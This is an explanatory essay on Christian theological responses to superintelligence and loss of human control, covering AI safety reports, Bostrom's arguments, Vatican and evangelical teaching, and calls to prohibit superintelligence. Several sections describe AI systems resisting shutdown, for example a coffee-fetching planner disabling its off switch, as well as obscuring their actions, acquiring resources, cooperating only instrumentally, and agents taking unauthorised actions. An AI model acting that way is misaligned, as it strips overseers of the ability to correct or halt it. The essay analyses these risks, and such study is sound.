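# Christian theology on superintelligence and the loss of human control

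## What losing control of AI means, and the Christian ideas used to judge it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over whether people could keep control of such a machine. Churches and theologians have joined the argument. Some Christians think a machine could never escape its makers' control in any serious sense, while others want nobody to build a superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. They also disagree about what a loss of control would do to human beings, whom Christianity regards as creatures answerable to God for their actions. The debate uses terms from both AI safety research and theology.

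### Two ways to lose control

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors define control in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. They say people have lost control when one or more systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. The European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines loss of control more practically, as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Ordinary failures, such as a chatbot inventing a fact or threatening a user, are not a loss of control, because the developer can still retrain the chatbot or switch it off.

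Bengio and his co-authors call it active loss of control when an AI system behaves in ways that defeat oversight, for instance by obscuring what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions and stop checking them, because the decisions come too fast or are too opaque to follow, or because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Competition encourages this, since a company or government that insists on human review may fall behind one that does not. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) includes both kinds in a single definition. Much of the technical literature still deals only with the active kind, so findings about "loss of control" often don't apply to the passive kind.

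In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how a whole society could hand itself over to AI. They begin with why economies and states serve human wants. One reason is that people steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. A less visible reason, which Kulveit and colleagues consider more important, is that these systems cannot run without people. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages on what they want. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

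Once machines do the work more cheaply, wages shrink, and so does the purchasing power that gave firms a reason to serve people's wants. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. These changes reinforce one another, because companies that grow rich by replacing people can use the money to influence law and public opinion in favour of replacing more of them. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps even while the economy is booming. None of this requires a machine to lie or disobey, so Kulveit and colleagues think that alignment in the usual sense, making each AI system's goals and conduct match what its designers intend, would not be enough to prevent it.

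This argument is about incentives and has little direct evidence behind it so far. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. There is better evidence for the small habits from which a handover would grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected its mistakes less often when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. This is the same behaviour as in a civilisation's loss of control, but on a far smaller scale.

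*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes judging loss of control by what humans can no longer do, regardless of what machines can do. Much Christian writing also starts with humans, which is one reason it often seems to discuss a different problem from the one engineers focus on.

### Why a machine might resist

The secular case for active loss of control has three steps, and the British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the earliest. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the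 last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought human survival depended on building the machine early, and he considered it more likely than not that someone would do so before 2000. The date was wrong, but that does not by itself damage the reasoning. A more serious gap is that repeated improvements lead to an explosion only if each one is about as easy to make as the last, or easier. The argument also concerns only the machine's ability, so it gives no reason to expect the machine to be anything other than docile.

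In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A system could have superhuman skill of this kind and use it only to calculate the decimals of pi or count the grains of sand on a particular beach.

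Classical Christian thought holds that the intellect naturally seeks truth and the will seeks what the intellect presents as good. Readers formed by it may therefore find a supreme mind devoted to counting sand contradictory. Bostrom's narrow definition of intelligence avoids most of this conflict. He allows that there may be objective moral facts, and even that anyone who fully grasped them would feel bound to act on them. His thesis still holds if a system can plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty is needed to grasp those facts. Christian tradition has its own example of great intelligence with a corrupt aim in the fallen angels. The thesis shows that a highly intelligent system could have strange goals, not that the machines people actually build will have them.

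Bostrom next argues why an AI might resist human control. Some intermediate aims help with almost any final goal, so a capable planner will probably pursue them. The five he names are staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own reasoning, getting better technology and acquiring resources. He avoids calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an inner urge, and an agent can have a reason to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most adults do when they file a tax return.

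Suppose a machine's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it succeeds on 95 trips out of 100 if nobody switches it off. Its owner, however, switches it off on one trip in ten.

- If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of delivering the coffee is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%.
- If it first disables the switch, its chance is 95%.

A planner that ranks actions only by the chance of getting coffee will disable its off switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, in a line that the *International AI Safety Report* quotes, "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." The planner would do the same if its goal were to calculate the decimals of pi or to cure malaria. It would also have reason to acquire resources, since a spare machine would further raise its chance of success. Bostrom observes that even a system built to make just 32 paperclips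 could go on gathering resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

The argument in this example holds only if the machine understands what the switch does, can reach it, and has a goal that leaves out nearly everything else people care about. If its designers had given enough weight to leaving the switch alone, the ranking would reverse. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can do that reliably for a system far more capable than its designers, when developers shape a system's behaviour through training and cannot simply write down its goals. Good behaviour during a trial would not settle the question. Bostrom warns that a system that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will stop as soon as something else serves the goal better.

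Bostrom himself cautioned that knowing a system has reason to gather resources is not enough to predict what it will do, and that the case for unlimited acquisition is clearest for a machine with no serious rivals. Several mathematical models support the step from goals to resistance, but Bengio and his co-authors note that some of the most important ones assume, for simplicity, that every way a system could generalise from its training is equally likely, which is false. Researchers also cannot directly observe a "goal" inside present systems. The 2026 edition of their report adds that, besides the capability, a system would need a tendency to use it against its overseers, and people would have to deploy the system somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

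Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 experimental studies of behaviour such as deception and self-preservation, and judged the risk "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Most of the studies found signs of the behaviour, but in artificial settings, so the results may not carry over to real use. The studies tested models released up to mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026.

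This argument does not require the machine to be conscious. Words such as "goal", "deceive" and "resist" describe what a system does, and Bengio and his co-authors state that their terms do not presuppose sentience. Christians disagree about whether it is legitimate to talk about an artefact this way.

### The Christian ideas

Good's abstract ends by echoing Genesis: "probably Man will construct the deus ex machina in his own image." In Genesis 1, God makes human beings in the divine image, and Christians derive human dignity from that act. The text never explains what the image is. Herzfeld, in *Theology and Technology*, sorts the many answers into three groups.

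On the substantive reading, the image of God is something each person has, usually reason. Early Christian writers tended toward this reading, influenced by Aristotle's distinction between humans and other animals. Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that few theologians hold it now, because biologists have found partial versions of most supposedly unique human abilities in other species. The reading may have lost less support in the churches than in academic theology, as Catholic teaching still connects the image closely with the rational soul.

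On the functional reading, the image of God is the task of representing God on earth and ruling other creatures on God's behalf. Most modern readers take this rule to mean care as much as command. Gerhard von Rad, a German scholar of the Old Testament, compared the image to the statues that ancient kings set up in provinces where they could not appear in person. Dorobantu asks, as others have, whether a machine that governed the earth better than people do would then be the better image of God.

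The relational reading owes most to the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth. He noticed that God speaks in the plural ("Let us make") and creates humanity as a pair, male and female. Barth took the plural to refer to God's life as Trinity. On this reading, being in God's image means living in relationship with God and with other people.

Conscience is the capacity to judge whether a particular act is right or wrong and to recognise the judgment as binding. Paul writes in Romans that even people without the biblical law have its demands written on their hearts. Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, treated conscience as reason applying general moral knowledge to a particular case. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, described it as a person's most secret core, where the person is alone with God. The council also warned that habitual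 sin can leave a conscience almost blind. If habit can dull conscience, people could also weaken it by ceasing to use it, so handing decisions to AI has a moral side that the secular definitions leave out.

The Fall is the event in Genesis 3 in which the first humans disobey God after hearing that doing so will make them like gods. Christians read it as history, as symbol or as some of both, and they disagree about the damage it did. Catholics say that sin wounded human nature but did not destroy it. Reformed Protestants, who follow the tradition of John Calvin, hold that sin affects every human faculty, including reason. Eastern Orthodox writers emphasize inherited death more than inherited guilt. All three traditions conclude that good intentions and better tools will not by themselves make people good, including the people who build AI.

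Idolatry means giving something people have made the trust or obedience that belongs to God. Psalm 115 mocks idols because they have mouths but cannot speak, a criticism that does not apply to a chatbot. Its warning that those who make idols become like them is more relevant to AI. Using a powerful tool is not idolatry, but it is hard to say where reliance becomes worship. Bostrom imagines three roles for a superintelligence: an oracle that answers every question, a genie that carries out every command and a sovereign that governs the world. Dorobantu points out that these closely resemble the roles monotheists assign to God. He thinks people may well grant a superintelligence such power voluntarily, for convenience.

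Providence is God's governing of history toward its end. The classical doctrine holds that God works through creatures' choices rather than replacing them. In Genesis, for example, Joseph tells the brothers who sold him into slavery that they meant to harm him but God meant it for good. Belief in providence therefore leaves people responsible for what they do. It also does not guarantee that any particular disaster will be prevented, although some Christians believe it rules out human extinction.

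"Human ethical essence" is shorthand for the capacities that make humans moral beings, chiefly conscience, freedom, responsibility and love. It is not a doctrinal term or another name for the image of God. Churches teach that infants and people with advanced dementia bear God's image in full, whatever their abilities. One can therefore hold that AI may erode people's moral capacities but could never reduce their worth.

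### How much authority the documents carry

An encyclical is a teaching letter from the pope. Popes do not normally claim infallibility for encyclicals, but Catholics owe them serious assent, which the Second Vatican Council called a religious submission of mind and will. This is less than the faith owed to a defined dogma, and some parts of an encyclical call for more assent than others. Pope Leo XIV repeats settled doctrine when he defends human dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his encyclical of May 2026. Catholics have more room to disagree with a pope's judgment about what a technology can do or which regulation would work, because that judgment depends on information that may be mistaken.

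A Vatican doctrinal note ranks lower than a pope's own letter. Two Vatican departments, one responsible for doctrine and the other for culture and education, issued *Antiqua et Nova*, the January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence. Pope Francis approved it, so it shares in his ordinary teaching authority.

The Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, has no office that can issue binding teaching, because its congregations govern themselves. A resolution, such as the one it adopted on AI in June 2023, records the opinion of the delegates who voted at that year's meeting. It does not bind churches or members, but it is good evidence of what active Southern Baptists were willing to support.

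An article by a theologian such as Dorobantu or Herzfeld has only the authority of its arguments. Even a pope has no special authority on whether a particular AI system would evade a command to shut down, and has to rely on the evidence available to any other reader.

### Five positions

Recent Vatican teaching, including *Magnifica Humanitas*, treats AI as a human product with no soul, a tool for which people remain responsible. Other Christians accept that superintelligence could escape control and ask that nobody build it until someone can show how to prevent that. Followers of Jacques Ellul, a French Protestant sociologist, think that technology as a whole escaped human control long ago and that AI is its latest form. Another group reasons from the Fall and expects that, because humans disobeyed God, the things they create will disobey them. Still others think the alarm is mistaken, either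 because they doubt that such machines are coming or because they believe that people who fear them underestimate God's control over history.

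## The view that AI has no soul and stays a tool

Most official church teaching on AI treats it as a tool. On this view, AI can do terrible harm but has no will of its own, so the danger comes from the people who build it, use it and defer to it.

The best argument for this view starts from the classical idea that the will seeks what the intellect presents as good. If a machine understands nothing, it cannot will anything, however purposeful it looks. Engineers could not give it a soul, because in Catholic doctrine God creates each human soul directly.

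The most obvious evidence against this view is that chatbots talk about wishes and fears. Its defenders can reply that developers train chatbots on writing by people who had wishes and fears, so a chatbot's sentence "I want to be free" proves no more about an inner life than the same line would in a novel. They also readily accept that AI outperforms people at many tasks, since a crane is a tool and lifts more than a person can.

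They also make a practical argument about blame. In October 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, Pope Leo XIV told a meeting of AI experts that "Machines are tools, not persons", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He warned that legal personhood for AI could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people facing "a faceless entity". For example, a company whose AI agent broke into a hospital's records might then blame the agent, which cannot feel shame and owns only what the company chose to give it.

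### The argument of *Antiqua et Nova*

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, published in January 2025, gives the fullest version of the case. Its argument runs roughly as follows, although the note does not number the steps.

1. "Intelligence" means different things in people and in machines. In people it is a faculty of the whole person, while in AI research it means performing certain tasks well.
2. Human intelligence is embodied, relational and open to truth.
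3. AI systems perform functions by calculating from data, and they have none of these qualities.
4. A moral agent must be able to recognise the good, choose freely and accept the consequences.
5. Only people can do this, so moral responsibility for what AI does stays with people.

The Vatican note *Antiqua et Nova* traces the functional meaning of intelligence to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who organised the 1956 workshop that launched AI research. McCarthy wanted machines to behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human being. The Turing test applies a similar standard, counting a machine as intelligent if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. The note objects that this standard covers only the machine's responses, not how it produced them. It also warns that if intelligence is the performance of tasks, and society values people for their intelligence,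 then an unconscious patient or a frail old man would seem to be worth less, contrary to the teaching on the image of God.

The departments use "embodied" to mean that soul and body form a single nature, and that the human mind does not normally know anything without the body. Someone who has been seriously ill, for example, knows things about illness that no medical record contains. "Relational" means that people learn with and through one another, and that intelligence finds its fullest expression in dialogue and solidarity. The third quality, openness to truth, draws on Aquinas's distinction between two ways the same intelligence works. *Ratio* reasons step by step toward a judgment, and *intellectus* grasps a truth directly, as when someone sees why a proof works. AI imitates step-by-step reasoning impressively, but the departments deny that it can think and hold that it lacks the human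 heart's openness to truth and goodness.

The note is not entirely clear about whether this difference is permanent. In one place it says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, which suggests that a better system might. Elsewhere it says that no device working solely with data can measure up to what people learn from experiences such as an illness or a sunset. The second claim fits the rest of the argument better. If moral discernment requires a life lived in a body among other people, a machine that gave perfect moral advice would still be imitating it. On this reading, the argument also doesn't depend on the note's dated description of AI as mostly "narrow" systems with one job each. By late 2026 a single general-purpose model could do most of the jobs on the note's list, such as translating, answering questions and making images, but that alone would not give it a body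 or a conscience.

The last step needs more support than the others. Even if a machine is not a moral agent, it doesn't follow that some person is responsible for what it does. A landslide is not a moral agent either, and often nobody is to blame for one. The departments support the step by pointing out that people design AI systems and decide what they are for, and that people who act on a system's results are answerable for the power they have handed to it. The departments also argue that even when nobody can reconstruct the path a system follows, it ultimately pursues goals that humans assigned.

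They then concede that complex neural networks make it hard to establish who is responsible for a bad outcome, which may appear only years later. They also concede that as models become better at learning independently, people's ability to control them "may effectively diminish". They conclude that only people can be responsible, and demand that institutions make particular people answerable at each stage, since this will not happen by itself.

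### What Leo XIV repeats and what he complicates

In the Vatican's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Leo refers readers to the earlier note and restates its view in paragraphs 97 to 105. He writes that AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence and often surpass it in speed, but have no experiences or body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love or responsibility means. In his view, they have no conscience, because they do not judge good and evil or bear responsibility for consequences, and they "do not understand what they produce". He describes their learning as a statistical adjustment to data and feedback, without the inner growth that people gain from mistakes and forgiveness.

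Just before this list of denials, however, Leo admits that anything he writes about AI may soon be out of date and that everyone, including the people who design these systems, has only a limited understanding of how they work. He writes that current systems are "more 'cultivated' than 'built'" because developers create a framework in which the intelligence grows and do not design every detail. Scientists do not yet know how the systems represent information internally or what their computations do.

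Leo holds that understanding requires a life with a body, relationships and a spiritual dimension, and he is certain that AI has no such life. He can therefore be sure that a system understands nothing even if nobody knows what is happening inside it, and almost nothing that researchers could find inside a neural network would count against his view. But someone who knows that a system lacks understanding in this sense still does not know what the system will do next.

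Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who studies the internal structure of AI models, spoke at the encyclical's presentation in May 2026. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he agreed that models are grown and said that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear, grief and unease, though he did not know what this meant. On the Vatican's terms, the finding is compatible with the encyclical, because a state can function in some ways like human fear without anyone feeling afraid. But Olah asked for further discernment on what these systems are, while Leo states that AI feels neither joy nor pain. Olah's speech gave no experimental details, so it is better evidence that informed people regard the question as open than for any particular answer.

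The word "cultivated" causes more trouble for another part of the earlier argument. *Antiqua et Nova* bases human responsibility partly on the idea that people assign AI systems their goals and designers establish the processes that govern them. But a system that developers grow may behave in ways that nobody assigned. Developers can still be responsible for such a system, but their responsibility has to be more like an owner's responsibility for an animal. In Exodus, the owner of an ox that gores someone to death goes free if the ox had never done such a thing, but is guilty if he knew it was in the habit of goring and failed to keep it in. The ox is not a moral agent and the owner did not choose the death, so the verdict depends on what the owner knew. By this standard, developers are not excused because they do not fully understand their systems. If they know that a system sometimes behaves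 in ways they did not intend, they are in the same position as the owner who knew his ox was dangerous.

Leo also qualifies the word "tool". In a message to a June 2025 conference, published by the Vatican (2025), he quoted Pope Francis's description of AI as "above all else a tool" and wrote that tools draw much of their ethical force from the intentions of the people who use them. In the encyclical he puts more weight on design. He argues that every technical tool embodies choices through what it measures, ignores and optimises. If a system treats some lives as less worthy, or gives people no way to appeal, it is already more than a tool "to be used well". *Antiqua et Nova* had also denied that technology is neutral, so the encyclical shifts the emphasis without changing doctrine. But its argument rules out the simplest form of the view, in which the ethics of AI depend entirely on how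 people use it.

### Two Protestant statements

American evangelicals reached similar conclusions before the Vatican published its note. In April 2019 the Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy agency of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Nearly 70 evangelical leaders signed its twelve articles of affirmations and denials. Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019) quotes the article on responsibility, in which the signatories approve of using AI to inform moral decisions. They deny that humans can or should hand over moral accountability to "any form of AI that will ever be created" because, they say, God will judge only human beings, both for their own actions and for those of their tools.

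This goes further than the Vatican's "currently", because it covers every future machine. The Vatican bases its argument about agency on an analysis of human intelligence, which a sceptic can examine and dispute, whereas the signatories appeal directly to a judgment that God will carry out. They also claim, in a passage quoted in Religion News Service's *Evangelicals issue principles on benefits, challenges of artificial intelligence* (2019), that technology is incapable of moral agency, while accepting that it often "mimics or exceeds" human ability at processing data. They apply the principle to war, where they deny that anyone can delegate moral culpability to AI.

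The signatories of the ERLC's AI statement denied that the use of AI is morally neutral. Yet at the launch Jason Thacker, who led the project, came close to the view that AI is a neutral tool, like a hammer. Strode (2019) reported in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* that Thacker said scripture never condemns a tool for being evil and that it is human beings who are "evil and sinful and broken". The two positions are compatible if sinful people build their faults into what they make, but the statement did little to develop this idea. Tripp Parker, a machine learning leader at Amazon who reviewed the statement before publication and signed it, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" on how sin affects the development of AI.

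The Southern Baptist Convention is more explicit in *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies*, a resolution its delegates adopted in June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* (2023) describes it as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. The delegates declare that the Fall has harmed both the development and the use of these technologies. They add that people design tools with particular values in mind, and that the tools then shape their users "in subtle, yet meaningful ways", including how users understand God. Even so, they hold that humans alone, as moral agents whom God created, bear responsibility for developing and using AI.

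The Catholic and evangelical documents agree almost entirely on responsibility, and they agree that a person's worth does not depend on what the person can do. They differ in how much they rely on human abilities to explain why people are unlike machines. The Southern Baptist delegates object that society often defines humanity by its capacities, and hold that people are human because of a status God gave them. If a future machine appeared to reason about right and wrong as well as a wise judge, the Vatican would have to argue that it was only imitating moral judgment, whereas the delegates could reply that no ability would give it the standing of a human being. The delegates' answer is simpler, but it offers little to anyone who does not already believe that God granted such a status. The Catholic account relies more on claims about human abilities, which a non-believer can debate and may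 also reject.

The documents were also written at different stages of AI's development. In 2019 the familiar examples were voice assistants and driverless cars, and the evangelical signatories were mostly concerned about what people would do with them. Leo was writing about systems whose makers could not fully explain them, and he gives much more attention to opacity and to who is accountable for a decision. The delegates of 2023 asked government and industry to regulate AI with "utmost care" but did not say how. Both Protestant documents express confidence that no technology can overturn God's plans, a belief some Christians use to argue against alarm about AI.

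The basic view also appears outside Rome and the United States. In October 2026 the Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argued that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*. He too worried about people, warning that AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God".

### What the view implies about control

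These documents contain no promise that people will stay in control. The Vatican departments expected control to become harder as systems learn more independently. In remarks that appear in TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*, Leo has asked whether people will be able to control these machines in future and whether humanity risks becoming a victim of its own inventions.

On this view, an AI cannot rebel as a person can. To rebel, someone must recognise an authority and refuse to obey it, as Adam and Eve do in Genesis and the fallen angels do in Christian tradition. If a machine disabled its off switch, that would be a dangerous product fault rather than an act of rebellion. The right response would be to stop the machine and then find out who built it, who put it to work and who ignored the warnings. Critics reply that a system without a soul could still escape control if it had the ability and a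 goal that escape would serve.

The harms that the Vatican documents describe in most detail come from opacity and delegation. When nobody can see how a system reached its result, it is hard to correct errors or say who was at fault. People start delegating decisions to AI because it is easy to use and its answers look objective. Leo is especially concerned about decisions on jobs, credit, public services and people's reputations.

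Suppose a welfare office starts using an AI system to score how likely applicants are to commit fraud. At first an official reads every file and treats the score as advice. But the files are long and the scores are usually right, so after a year the official approves whatever the system recommends. A woman with an old conviction then loses her benefits. The official tells her the system made the decision, and the developer says the office was responsible for checking it, so she has nobody to argue with. Quoting Francis, Leo writes that automated systems do not know compassion, mercy, forgiveness or the hope that people can change. An official might have noticed that the woman had changed, but the system can take account of this only if someone has given it data that show the change.

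The system in this example does exactly what its owners want, and they could switch it off at any time. Under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, nobody has lost control of it, since people still have a clear way to regain any control they have given up. Leo would say that something had already gone wrong, and an off switch would not satisfy him if the official stopped reading the files. He argues that when an algorithm in practice decides who is worthy of help and no person answers for the judgment, political responsibility disappears along with compassion. He therefore wants an identifiable person who must justify each decision, and a way for the people it affects to challenge it.

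## The view that superintelligence should not be built until it can be controlled

Making someone answerable for an AI system's decisions achieves little if nobody can stop the system. Some Christians therefore want the question of control settled before anyone builds a superintelligence. They believe that active loss of control, in which a system defeats its overseers, could literally happen. They need not believe that machines could have souls. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI and is one of the best-known holders of this view, firmly denies that machines could have them.

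### From winning the race to a prohibition

On 21 May 2025 two American evangelical leaders allied with President Donald Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent him an open letter. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that Moore had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign and that Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. In the letter, which appears in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), Moore and Rodriguez tell Trump that divine providence has made him the world's leader to guide AI, and that God has positioned him for "such a time as this". The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which a queen learns that she may have gained her throne to save her people.

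They make a modest request for an advisory council that would include people of faith and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They don't want development to slow down, and they insist that the United States win the AI race: "There is no alternative. We must win." They welcome powerful tools that cure diseases, but they oppose building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control".

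These demands are compatible only if winning the race means having the best controllable tools. If it means having the most capable system, controllable or not, a country might have to build the machine that Moore and Rodriguez rule out. They never say which they mean. The theologian Ted Peters, who co-signed the letter, suggests in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025) that a dominant America might be able to protect the planet from the technology's damage. He also reads the letter as a request for government to stop development "before a monster gets loose", which is stronger than anything Moore and Rodriguez ask for.

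Five months later Moore did call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, by signing the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, released it on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The one-sentence statement says the prohibition should be "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), is now dated the following March on its website. The religious signatories it names are Moore, Benanti and Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, in a list that also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon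 and Prince Harry. Moore repeated the earlier letter's sentence about uncontrollable machines and added that creating superintelligence would be "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim was milder, warning against racing ahead without "clear and morally informed parameters".

Signatories disagreed about whether they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement that developers of a dangerous technology take adequate safety measures. Until someone can meet that requirement, it has the same effect as a ban. According to The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. This suggests that the first condition was still far from being met.

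Public support is easier to measure, but the Institute overstated the results of its poll. The poll found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, claimed on the basis of the 5% figure that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone could easily want AI regulated because of fraud or job losses and have no opinion about superintelligence.

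### The Rome statement and Benanti's essay

In the same week, about 40 Christian and Jewish leaders, scholars and technologists met in Rome and produced a joint statement. The American Security Foundation organised both, according to EPPC (2025), a conservative think tank in Washington whose president, Ryan Anderson, signed the statement. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates the signing to 23 October. Deseret News' *Would your favorite AI tool get an F in faith* (2025), a report from the event with photographs of the signing, dates it to 22 October, the day the Institute released its own statement. Moore and Kim signed both statements.

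Superintelligence is a small part of the Rome text, which is ten pages long and based on five principles: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. Going by Deseret News's account, participants were at least as worried about chatbots that harm children or misrepresent religion, and their most concrete plan was for four universities to grade AI models on how they treat faith. But the signatories do draw a "collective moral red line", which is that humans must not develop superintelligence until they agree that it is "safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

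Kim (2026) returned to the Rome meeting in a July newspaper article, *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, which also described a second gathering in Athens that May and argued that regulation can be "a guardrail, not a brake". That phrase fairly describes most of what the Rome signatories wanted, but not the red line, which would stop one kind of development completely until the conditions were met.

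Early in 2026, Benanti explained this view at greater length in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. Despite the title, it is an adviser's essay and has no teaching authority. He argues that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul and that no algorithm can have "the breath of life". He concludes that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. He considers it morally unacceptable to build uncontrollable systems or to hand them too many critical decisions. He would allow superintelligence to be developed only with a verified scientific consensus on safety and control and with public consent, and he wants binding treaties to enforce limits.

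One reader replied beneath the essay that nobody knows what souls do, so we can't infer what a machine will be capable of from its lack of one. That is a reason to share Benanti's worry about people submitting to "a new, lifeless authority", because the worry grows as the machine becomes more capable. The reader's point would be a serious problem for anyone who argued that AI must be harmless because it has no soul.

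### Where the shared wording came from

The conditions in these texts are so similar that coincidence is very unlikely. An earlier appeal to Pope Leo XIV, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, helps explain the similarity. A group of experts presented it on 12 September 2025, during a Vatican-sponsored meeting. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025), by a member of the group, describes the drafting. Benanti, Russell, Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio met with about ten others in the Vatican, where they argued over commas and debated the meaning of "superintelligence".

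| Text | Who must judge it safe and controllable | What the public must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Fraternity in the age of AI*, September 2025 | "broad scientific consensus" | "clear and broad public consent" |
| Statement on Superintelligence (Hardin), October 2025 | "broad scientific consensus" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Rome joint statement (Christian Daily), October 2025 | humanity as a whole ("we agree") | want it ("desired by the broader public") |
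| Benanti, early 2026 | "broad, verified scientific consensus" | "clear public consent" |

The Rome signatories also define superintelligence almost exactly as the Institute does. Benanti's sentence about uncontrollable systems and over-delegation closely resembles the one in the September appeal.

Representatives of the Institute also passed the evangelical letter to journalists, and Perrigo saw it as a sign of "growing ties between religious and AI safety groups". Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* discloses that the Institute donates to the outlet's publisher. Transformer also published Benanti's essay. At the September meeting, Tegmark said he would be "delighted" if the pope wrote an encyclical calling AI "our tool, not our master", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025).

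The four texts are not independent judgments. To a large extent they come from one alliance whose members kept signing each other's statements, so treating them as the same conclusion reached by separate Christian bodies overstates the agreement. This overlap does not prove that the Institute wrote the red line in the Rome statement or that campaigners told clergy what to say, and popes were calling AI a tool before Tegmark suggested it.

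In Rome, the religious signatories changed the Institute's conditions by dropping the requirement for scientific consensus and requiring humanity to agree. This gives ordinary people more of a say but is harder to check. The signatories also addressed a danger that neither of the Institute's conditions covers, writing that people must refuse to worship AI "no matter its achievements".

### Stewardship, the neighbour and human agency

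The theological case for the demand starts with stewardship. In Genesis 2:15 God puts the first human in a garden to work it and take care of it. The Rome signatories believe that people can "co-create with the Divine" and are responsible to God for looking after humanity and the world. A steward manages someone else's property. He may improve it, but he has no right to give it away, and building a machine that nobody could later correct would come close to giving it away. He can usually repair an ordinary mistake, but he might not get the chance to repair this one.

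Stewardship can also be a reason to build. In Jesus's parable of the talents, the master condemns a servant who, out of fear, buried the money he was given to look after. Kristine Torjesen, who signed the Rome statement as president of BioLogos, a faith and science organisation, thinks AI could help overcome major environmental and health problems. If controllable tools can deliver these solutions, people lose little by refusing to build superintelligence. Moore takes this view, calling superintelligence "completely unnecessary", but he offers no evidence for it. The line between such tools and superintelligence is also hard to draw when developers keep making the same general-purpose models better at nearly everything.

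Christian Daily reports that Torjesen also appeals to the commandment to love one's neighbour and to Jesus's words about "the least of these". Her examples are mostly present harms, such as governments using facial recognition to find and arrest members of minorities. The same duty would apply to superintelligence, because an uncontrolled system would endanger people who never agreed to the risk and could not avoid it. Deuteronomy similarly requires anyone who builds a house to put a parapet around the flat roof so that nobody falls off. The owner must do this before any accident has happened, even if most guests would never fall.

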